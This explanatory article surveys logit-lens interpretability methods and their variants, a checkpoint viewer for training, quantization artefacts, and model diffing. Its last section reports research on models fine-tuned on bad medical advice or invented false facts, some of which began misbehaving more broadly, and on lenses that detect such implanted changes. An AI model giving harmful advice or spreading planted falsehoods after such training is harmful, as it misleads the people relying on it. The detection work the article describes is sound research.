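An image classifier produces labels only at its last layer, so an analyst has to train a probe or draw a map to find out which label an earlier layer favours. The logit lens is a quicker method for transformer language models. It can apply the model's own output step at any layer because the residual stream keeps the same length throughout. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *Interpreting GPT: The Logit Lens*. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why language models miscount the letters in a word.

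### From a hidden state to a ranking of tokens

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and one token position, often called the hidden state. The logit lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by it gives each token a score, or logit, which is high when the vector points the same way as that token's row. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranking.

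Suppose the residual stream h has only two entries and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "1", "2" and "3", whose unembedding rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The correct answer is "2". At some layer h is (1, 7). Normalisation divides it by 5, the root mean square of its entries, which gives (0.2, 1.4). The logits are 0.2, 1.4 and −0.2, and the probabilities are 20%, 67% and 13%. If the next layer adds (6, −6), h becomes (7, 1) and the probabilities become 73%, 22% and 4%. This layer therefore changes the most probable token from the correct answer, "2", to "1".

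A lens viewer usually draws a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token position, and puts the top-ranked token in each cell. Each cell is a prediction of the token that follows the one in its column, and reading down the layers shows how that prediction develops. In the prompt "The number of p's in apple is", the count should therefore appear in the column for "is". The column for "apple" contains predictions of the word after "apple", so it may never show "2", even if the model computes the count at that position and stores it for later.

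Showing only the top-ranked token also hides the lower-ranked ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer in which users can pin a token and see its rank in every cell, so they can follow a correct answer even where it ranks only second or tenth.

### Twelve models and three possible answers

Datta and colleagues tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which had further training to follow requests. The base models were Qwen 2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). All date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

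The prompts for the base models used five phrasings, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The next token had to be the count, so the model could not spell the word out first. The researchers used 10,000 prompts, with the correct answers divided equally between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%.

Most models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama base models spread their answers roughly evenly regardless of the true count. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. The larger models were no better.

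These answering patterns also affect the results on letter position. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen and Gemma had particular trouble with letters at the start of a word, at the end, or at both. A letter at both ends occurs at least twice, so a model that always answers "1" must get it wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that a letter's position affects these models' accuracy.

### Where the correct count is readable

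To find out whether the layers contain the count at all, Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer. They took words from Wiktionary, grouped them by how often the letter occurs, and kept the test words separate from the training words so that a probe could not succeed by memorising them. In Qwen2.5-3B, they compared three positions:

| Position of the probe | What it predicts | Accuracy |
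|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | Count within that token | Above 90% in the first layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% throughout |

At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers in the other models too. The correct count was readable even when the model answered wrongly. Some of this information was missing at the end of the prompt, the only position from which the model predicts its answer.

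Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct answer and then fail to express it, but the probes support a weaker claim. Each probe is for a single letter, so it could be extracting the word's spelling and doing the counting itself. If a layer had one direction for "p", along which each "p" in the word added the same amount, a linear probe could read off the number even if no part of the model used it to answer the question. Asking the model about the "a"s in the same words and testing the "p" probe would help to show whether the model or the probe is counting. If the probe did just as well as before, the layer would contain the spelling rather than the answer.

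### Where the wrong count wins

The researchers then applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt. They took two readings in each layer, one just before the attention step and one just before the MLP. Any change between these readings comes from attention, and any change between the second reading and the start of the next layer comes from the MLP. For each reading they calculated the gap

Δp = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct count),

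and they averaged it over about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In percentage points of probability, the changes were:

| Step | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP of the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues call these parts negative components and say that they suppress the correct answer. They found much the same profile in the larger and the instruction-tuned models.

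The gap can also widen without suppression. It will be close to zero at a layer where no number has much probability yet, and it has to be positive at the output because the sample contains only wrong answers. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.02 and the correct "2" has 0.01 at some middle layer, and they end at 0.50 and 0.25. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.25, but "2" has become 25 times as likely, and "1" is twice as likely as "2" at both points.

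The figures for Qwen are consistent with something similar. The paper also reports that the last layer raises the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 points. If the 9 and 8 points in the table measure the change in the gap, the gap widened by only 17, so the correct count must have gained about 13 points in the same layer. The last layer would then make both numbers more likely, but the wrong one by more. Counting how often the correct number ranked first at each layer would show whether it was ahead at earlier layers.

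### What the interventions tested

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They paired a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with one that had a different word, a different letter or both. They measured the model's preference for the first prompt's correct answer by

Δ = L(correct) − average L(the two likeliest wrong tokens),

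where L is a token's logit. Unlike the gap in probabilities, Δ stays the same when all the candidates become more likely in proportion. They then copied one activation at a time from the first run into the second and calculated the share of the preference that this restored:

(Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second).

A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means the copy pushed the model further from the answer.

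Information about the word and the letter reached later positions from the middle layers onwards. No single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) carried much of it. Effects were typically below 5% and scattered over many layers. But one late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative effect of about 10 to 15%, which the researchers take as further evidence of late suppression.

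Support for the explanation is limited because the two experiments used different prompts. The lens readings come from questions that the models got wrong, while the patching used only pairs where the model favoured the correct answer to the first prompt. A direct test would be to switch off the late components on the wrongly answered prompts and count how many answers became correct. The paper reports no such test and leaves ways of reducing the errors to future work.

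### An earlier case with misleading examples

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt removed components from language models. They prompted the models with several solved examples followed by a new question. The examples had correct answers in one version and wrong ones in the other, where a positive film review might be labelled "negative". The researchers decoded an answer from every layer and compared the accuracy for the two versions.

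In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. The two accuracies diverged sharply at what the researchers call the critical layer, and with wrong examples the accuracy then kept falling towards the output. An answer taken from a middle layer could therefore be better than the final one, so they call the effect overthinking. They traced part of it to attention heads in the late layers that attend to the earlier examples and copy their wrong answers. Removing these heads reduced the effect.

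Removing the heads changed the result, which is better evidence of a cause than the counting study provides. The heads that Halawi and colleagues found copy a mistake from the prompt, but a letter-counting prompt contains no wrong answer to copy. Datta and colleagues' later work therefore suggests that late layers can also favour a wrong answer when nothing in the prompt points to it.

The agreement between the two versions in the early layers is harder to interpret. Their representations may have been alike there, or the logit lens may have extracted too little from either to show a difference.

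### Why the plain lens can mislead

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers have to do this. Earlier layers can use any direction that suits the next calculation, and later layers can rotate, amplify and mix what they receive.

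In the two-entry example, suppose a middle layer stores "2" along the first coordinate and later layers swap the coordinates. At the middle layer, the state (7, 1) stands for "2", but the logit lens gives "1" a probability of 73%. An analyst would conclude that the model had the wrong answer and corrected it later, although the answer never changed.

According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the statistics of hidden states differ more when more layers separate them. It also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

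This matters more for the earlier layers than for the main result on counting, which concerns the last two layers, where the plain lens works best. If "2" is missing from the middle rows of the grid, the model may have no count there, or it may have one in a form that the output step can't read.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, gives each layer a trained map of its own:

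softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)).

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b at each layer until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible over many texts. In the example above, training could produce an A that swaps the two coordinates back.

Gurnee and colleagues object that this objective rewards a lens for correlating with the output, whatever the layer is doing. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public viewer for another lens, illustrates the problem with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Qwen answers correctly without writing down any steps, and a natural way to do so is to infer "spider" from the webs and then "eight" from "spider". At a layer that represents "spider", a tuned lens matches the output better if it shows "eight". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output in this way, and they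 consider it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

An analyst looking for an error could therefore place the answer several layers too early. Training the tuned lens on counting prompts would make this worse. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best match to the model's output on these prompts would nearly always be "1", so the lens could show "1" even at a layer that held the correct count. The tuned lens is better suited to finding how early one can predict the model's final output.

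### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the trained map with a measurement of cause and effect. If one nudges a single entry of the residual stream at some layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters every entry of the final state by some amount. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects for very small nudges. It differs from text to text, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

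J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then computes

softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. In the example with swapped coordinates, J also swaps them, turning (7, 1) into (1, 7), and the lens correctly favours "2".

The average covers effects on the current position and on all later ones. A count stored at "apple" for use at "is" could therefore appear in the column for "apple", where the logit lens would probably miss it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the logit lens as tracing predictions and the J-lens as decoding "computational dispositions". Fitting the J-lens is slow because each prompt needs one backward pass through the network for every entry of the residual stream. After that, a reading takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

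Gurnee and colleagues applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" in the early layers to "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the word in the last layers. In another test, the model had to count the characters in each line of a text without writing the numbers down. At the end of a 40-character line, the middle layers showed "forty", along with near misses such as 39, 41 and 43.

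The researchers also tested whether these directions affect what the model says. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered "Soccer", they swapped the J-lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and it answered "Rugby". In a larger version of the test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from J-lens directions, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-lens part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. Some difference is expected because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output words, but its size shows how little of a layer's activity directly affects the reported answer.

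The J-lens has several limits:

- It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and in roughly the first third of the model its readings are mostly noise.
- An average removes effects that depend on context. A direction that makes "two" more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half would vanish from J. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) accordingly finds, as Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise it, that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts.
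- J is a straight-line approximation to a calculation that isn't linear. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the resulting bias and find that the readings mostly reflect words the model might produce soon. A count that the model needs much later could therefore be hard to see.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that the J-lens will be a "useful (but limited)" tool for tasks such as generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour. The result may depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on a small model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, and that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers.

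### How the lens changes the layer one finds

The noise in the early layers may come from the lens more than from the model. To compute J for an early layer, one has to work backwards from the output through all the layers in between, and errors can build up on the way. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes only this backward calculation. For example, it treats the number that each normalisation divides by as fixed, and where a layer multiplies two signals together, it splits the credit evenly between them. The resulting lens often finds a concept much earlier:

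| Text and position | Concept | First layer with the J-lens | First layer with the R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", at "sushi" | Japan | 14 | 2 |
| "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", at "Jordan" | basketball | 20 | 4 |
| A text with the typing error "aganst", at the error | against | Never | 4 |

These are selected examples, but they show that the layer where a concept first appears can differ by more than ten between two lenses. An early appearance is also not always a step towards the answer. "Basketball" might appear at "Jordan" because the model associates the two, whatever the question is.

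The R-lens post tests whether the readings matter. For 30 two-step questions, it removes the direction for the intermediate concept, such as "Japan", from the activations near the end of the prompt. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This supports the view that the R-lens finds something the models use. In the smallest models, however, its readings were no better than those of the J-lens.

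Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built the J++ lens on this work. The plain J-lens gives equal weight to every position in its sample texts, including some that contribute mostly noise. J++ sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the version with eight clusters. Training chooses the weights w so that the lens shows the hidden step in questions where that step is known. For instance, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. J++ also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J directly.

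Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that J++ reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. But the fitting tasks also reward showing such steps, so tests on other tasks are more informative. In one such test, Petrowitsch and colleagues read the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. J++ ranked the words they were looking for higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, but gave mixed results when they read differences in activations.

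*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges the logit lens and its variants in a family tree. For a late error like the one in letter counting, the plain logit lens is a reasonable start and needs no fitting. To establish whether the correct count ever ranked above the wrong one in the middle layers, an analyst would need the J-lens or one of its successors, and would then have to remove the direction it finds to see whether the answer changes.

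## LensLapse: following layers through training

The lenses described so far are applied to a finished model. Training adjusts the weights slightly at each of many thousands of steps, and some developers publish copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a viewer that applies the logit lens to a series of checkpoints. It can show when in training an answer first appeared, as well as in which layer.

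### A grid with a time slider

Most of the paper's examples use Pythia, a family of language models built for research on training. Each original Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps on a collection of 300 billion tokens (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). Each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. LensLapse has ready-made results for 38 of these checkpoints in the models with 14 and 70 million parameters, and for 20 in the model with 160 million.

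The main display is the usual logit lens grid, with a slider that switches it between training checkpoints. The slider's scale is logarithmic, which gives more room to the early steps, where a lot happens. At step 16, Pythia-70M's predictions are nearly uniform. By step 64, five common tokens (the comma, the colon, the line break, "the" and "and") fill 67% of the cells across 16 test prompts, and by step 512 this falls to 36%.

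Clicking on a cell plots its trajectory, the probabilities of a few tokens at every checkpoint. By default these are the cell's three most likely tokens at the end of training and the correct continuation. Two other views cover the whole grid. The acquisition map colours each cell by the checkpoint at which it first predicted its final answer, and the difference view highlights the cells that have changed since a reference checkpoint.

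### "Tokyo" in Pythia-70M

Okada and colleagues follow the prediction at the last token of the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" at the final layer stays near zero until about step 1,000, and "Tokyo" first becomes the top prediction at step 8,000. It then loses that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. Its probability falls to 0.030 at step 32,000 and recovers to 0.082 by the end of training. "Tokyo" is the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints.

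The top tokens at the last position also differ between layers:

| Layer | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (final) | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| 5 | Japan | Tokyo |
| 4 | the | capital |
| 3 | the | business |
| 2 | the | producing |
| 1 | a | such |

At step 8,000 the answer ranks first only in the final layer, but by the end of training it also ranks first in layer 5. The layer where an answer appears therefore depends on the checkpoint. The lower rows are harder to interpret because the plain logit lens is unreliable far from the output.

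Comparing only two checkpoints would hide most of this history. The model seems to lose the fact between steps 8,000 and 32,000 and to learn it between 32,000 and 143,000, yet the final layer's answer is the same at steps 8,000 and 143,000. The acquisition map also leaves out the loss, because it dates the final-layer cell to step 8,000. A stricter rule, which dates an answer from when it reaches the top and stays there, would give a step later than 32,000. The map also can't show an answer that the model learned and then lost for good, because that answer isn't the cell's final one. For example, the correct answer to "Water is made of hydrogen and", "oxygen", reaches the top at step 8,000 but isn't there at the end.

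The probability curve also needs careful interpretation. The probability of "the" rises in the middle of training and then declines, which Okada and colleagues interpret as competition between a bias towards frequent words and knowledge of the fact. Because probabilities sum to 1, a rise in "the" lowers "Tokyo" even if the model's preference for Tokyo over other cities stays the same. For example, if "the" rose from 5% to 40% and all other tokens kept their relative probabilities, "Tokyo" would fall from 8% to about 5%. Users can add their own tokens to a live trace, so comparing "Tokyo" with "Osaka" would help to show whether the model had lost the fact or "the" had just become more likely. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

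Okada and colleagues also infer an order of learning from the training step at which each correct answer first ranks top. A piece of code does so at step 1,000, common phrases and grammar at 2,000 to 3,000, "Tokyo" at 8,000 and "Washington" at 32,000. This is weak evidence for a general progression from syntax to facts, because the step for a single fact varies more between models than the steps in this list vary between kinds of knowledge. "Tokyo" first ranks top at step 72,000 in the 14-million-parameter model, 8,000 in the 70-million model and 32,000 in the 160-million model.

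The dates might also change if the same model were trained again. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes from nine more random starts, each with differently composed batches of text. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Other answers that come and go

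Larger tests also find answers that appear and then disappear. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and gave it openings such as "Sue cried because", where the next pronoun should be "she". It scored 94% at step 925 and almost zero by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. They followed the margin

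log p(she) − log p(he),

which does not depend on how probable all the other words are. In the two runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse. The model had gone back to "he", the more common pronoun in the text. The same rule also rose and fell in the smaller public Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more.

Knowledge of facts also fluctuates. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. Between tests, the model learned some facts and forgot others, and it forgot 5.2% even of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

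A general decline in Pythia-70M may explain part of the dip in "Tokyo". Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all their models except the largest, and the dip falls within that window. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) connects late declines in small Pythia models to the output matrix, whose structure degenerates abruptly at about the time performance drops. The logit lens uses this matrix at every layer, so a change in the matrix can alter the whole grid even if the layers' representations stay the same. But "Tokyo" partly recovers, which suggests that a lasting decline is not the full explanation.

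One way to check whether a layer itself has changed is to measure what its contents do. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. They then estimated how much removing each feature would affect the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form. For a feature i at checkpoint c, they calculated the share

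|IE(i, c)| / Σ |IE(i, c′)|,

where IE is the estimated effect and the sum covers all the checkpoints compared. In the middle layer of Pythia-1B, a feature that responds to "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. An analyst who compared only the last two checkpoints would have taken it for a new feature.

### CNNComparator: two snapshots of a flower classifier

Before these tools, researchers usually studied training by picking a few snapshots. In *CNNComparator*, Zeng, Haleem and colleagues (2017) compared two snapshots of AlexNet learning to recognise 17 kinds of flower, taken after 10 and 100 passes through the training images. The tool colours each layer by the Euclidean distance between its weights in the two snapshots. The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, stood out, so the researchers examined it more closely.

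Within a layer, the tool measures the relative change of each weight from x to y as

d(x, y) = 2|x − y| / (|x| + |y|),

which runs from 0 to 2. A weight that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 scores 1, while one that goes from 0.500 to 0.502 scores only 0.004, although both have moved by 0.002. Most weights in conv5 had changed little, and the ones that had changed most seemed to be scattered at random. The channels were more informative. The later snapshot responded to more detailed patches of the images than the earlier one, but it still labelled a daffodil as a buttercup. Zeng and colleagues concluded that it was relying on the colour yellow, though they didn't recolour the flower to test this.

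The choice of conv5 is also uncertain, since Euclidean distance tends to be larger for layers with more weights. And because the overview compares weights instead of activations, it doesn't show how much a layer's changes affect the network's response to any image.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that showing a trend over time would be more natural than comparing two chosen points. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *DeepTracker*, object that with so many filters, images and training steps, it is hard to know which to compare. Their tool tracks weights and classification results throughout the training of ResNet-50, for which even a sampled log can exceed two terabytes. Before LensLapse, *NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined layers with a time slider. It maps the images at each block of a ResNet-50 and aligns the maps from neighbouring moments in training. LensLapse does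 not need this alignment because each of its cells holds a word and a probability, which mean the same thing at every checkpoint.

### How rounding creates false changes

A model has to be small enough to download if it is to run in a browser. One way to shrink it is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, which are about 0.008 apart if they cover the range from −1 to 1. If one weight in a matrix grows to 10 and the range is widened to between −10 and 10 to include it, the values are about 0.08 apart, and every weight within about 0.04 of zero is rounded to zero. Giving each channel its own scale limits this loss of precision to the channel with the outlier.

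Okada and colleagues compared several formats with a 32-bit reference on Pythia-70M. They counted how often the top token stayed the same, and the final-layer results were:

| Format | Step 8,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 | Size of one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 283 MB |
| 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 88% | 69% | 52% | 71 MB |
| 8-bit, one scale per channel | 95% | 85% | 71% | 72 MB |
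| 16-bit storage, 32-bit calculation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 142 MB |

The rounding error grows during training, which is especially harmful in a tool for comparing checkpoints. With one scale per matrix, rounding changes 12% of the top tokens at step 8,000 and 48% at step 143,000. The difference view would highlight many of these changes as if training had caused them, and a fact could seem to disappear late in training because of rounding alone. Rounding is most likely to change the top token when its lead is narrow. "Tokyo" ends in first place with a probability of only 0.082, so a small error could put another token ahead.

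LensLapse therefore stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Calculating in 16 bits would round the intermediate results as well as the weights. When the researchers tried this on a server, 5 of 56 top tokens changed at the last checkpoint.

Okada and colleagues attribute the growing error to outliers that emerge among the weights. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that Pythia models degrade more under 2- to 4-bit quantization the longer they train, and attributed this to the number of training tokens. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute that explanation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. In their own runs, quantization error rose sharply when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, was lowered at the end of training. After that, models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar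 errors. Pythia's learning rate falls through most of training, so its checkpoints alone can't separate the effect of more tokens from that of a lower learning rate.

The 8-bit result does not hold in every setting. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, which is over 100 times larger than Pythia-70M, using a more careful quantization method. The curves for 8 and 16 bits were nearly identical. When the 4-bit model failed on a question that the 16-bit model got right, the correct answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, but more weakly. At 2 bits it never emerged. An analyst who looked only at the 4-bit model might attribute an error to a late layer when rounding had caused it.

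A tool that displays intermediate layers has to be checked at those layers as well as at the output. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that quantized image classifiers largely kept their accuracy, while the heat maps that explain their decisions could change substantially. Okada and colleagues checked the intermediate layers, and their 16-bit format matched the reference in all 861 cells at each of the three checkpoints.

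### Small models and untested readings

The researchers timed LensLapse in browsers only on the three Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. The largest model it supports in the browser without extra work has 600 million parameters. Larger models need precomputed results or a server, and following any model's training requires saved checkpoints. The paper includes no user study.

The numerical check also doesn't establish whether the readings mean what they seem to. The logit lens gives the model's actual output only at the final layer, so there is no correct answer to compare a layer 3 reading with. The perfect agreement there shows only that the browser reproduces the lens's readings, including any misleading ones. Okada and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tuned lens support and reliability tests across model families to future work.

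## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Few developers keep a long series of checkpoints, but anyone who fine-tunes a model has at least the versions from before and after. Model diffing compares them to find what changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which fine-tuning made a model's medical advice worse.

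### A model that stopped recommending urgent care

Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations, and searched the answers for phrases that recommend urgent care, allowing for negations. The original model recommended urgent care in 27 answers (29.0%), and the fine-tuned model did so in 10 (10.8%).

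Any training on medical text might change this figure, so they also fine-tuned a copy of the base model in the same way on correct advice, as a placebo. The placebo model recommended urgent care for 36.6% of the prompts, which is not a statistically significant change. The fall therefore came from the bad advice, not from fine-tuning in general.

To locate the change, the researchers ran 150 medical prompts through the base model and the harmful version and calculated CKA between the two at every layer. The representations stayed similar through the early layers and differed in the last three, most at layer 22, the third from last. The profile across the layers was almost the same when they paraphrased the prompts (a correlation of 0.99) and when they fine-tuned with three different random seeds.

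These checks show that the late divergence doesn't depend on one particular wording or training run. They are less informative about the exact layer where the difference peaks. For example, two profiles could both show no difference for 21 layers, followed by differences of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 in one and 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 in the other. Their correlation would also be 0.99, even though the first peaks at layer 22 and the second at layer 23.

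Even a perfectly stable location is only a candidate cause. As with the image networks, the difference may have started in an earlier layer and become large only at layer 22. Fine-tuning could also produce the same side effect in every run, such as a more casual tone than the base model's. The difference at layer 22 might then reflect the tone and have little to do with the missing recommendations. The published CKA profile covers only the harmful version. A profile of the placebo would help, because a peak at the same layer would point to medical training in general. Ciaperoni and colleagues label the finding "correlational". Testing whether the layer causes the bad advice requires swapping activations between the two models at that layer and seeing whether the advice changes.

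The location also didn't carry over to larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, plain CKA was lowest at the last layer, which didn't help because that layer feeds directly into the output. The researchers switched to a version of CKA that first puts every coordinate on the same scale. In the Llama model, this version was lowest at layer 13 of 32. In Qwen3-4B it was lowest at layer 15 of 36, but they moved to layer 13 after an intervention at layer 15 produced several broken answers. In Qwen2.5-14B it was still lowest at the last layer, so they used the third from last, as in the small model. They therefore chose the layer partly by judgement in two of the three larger models.

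### The average difference on unrelated text

CKA gives one number per layer, which measures how much two models differ but not how they differ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method for reading the content of the difference. It needs both models, but works without the fine-tuning data or a prompt that brings out the new behaviour.

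The method runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models. At each of the first five token positions it calculates

δ_j = average over texts of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j)],

where h(j) is the residual stream at position j in the middle layer. Differences that depend on the content of a particular text tend to cancel in the average. What remains is a constant shift that fine-tuning has added whatever the text is about.

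Minder and colleagues turn this shift into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated words, which the model would naturally continue by repeating the last item, and records which token the model produces. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j to its residual stream at every position as it generates text. An automatic search finds the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.

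One of their models, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, had come to prefer cats although its fine-tuning data contained only sequences of numbers. Patchscope's tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned harmful advice and begun to misbehave more widely, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat model. At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. They used another language model to classify the tokens as relevant or not.

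The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had learned. The agent could ask both the base and the fine-tuned model a limited number of questions. A comparison agent received only ordinary answers. A grader that had the correct description for each model scored the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent saw | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
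|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Grade 2 requires little detail; for a model that had learned false facts about baking, naming the topic was enough. The agent gave a detailed description in fewer than a third of cases, but the agent with ordinary answers almost never did, even with ten times as many questions.

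Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the matching part from the base model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. The shift therefore helps with the fine-tuning data but tends to worsen predictions on other text, which fits the researchers' view that it is a form of overfitting. For example, if every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by making baking-related words more likely in every context.

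The method found little or no readable trace of the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and traces were weaker when the fine-tuning data were more varied. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy cases for testing tools of this kind. They chose the middle layer in advance because they expected the richest representations there, so this use of the lens can show what changed but doesn't establish in which layers.

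### Features shared by two models

An average keeps only one direction per position, while fine-tuning may change many things. Sparse autoencoders can separate these changes into features. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained one on layer 22 activations from both their models, so that each feature meant the same thing in both, and looked for the features whose average activity had changed most. Eight of the 20 most changed features had become weaker, including ones for confusion and for burns and toxic exposures. None of the eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so an analyst who looked only at that model would have missed them.

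The researchers named each feature by hand from the ten prompts that activated it most. They conclude that fine-tuning suppressed several concepts related to acute symptoms and promoted others related to long-term risk. But one of the two features that grew is about poisoning, overdose and injury emergencies, which doesn't fit this conclusion well.

A crosscoder goes a step further and gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned one. The activations of the two models are then approximately

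h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j(base) + b_base and h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j(chat) + b_chat,

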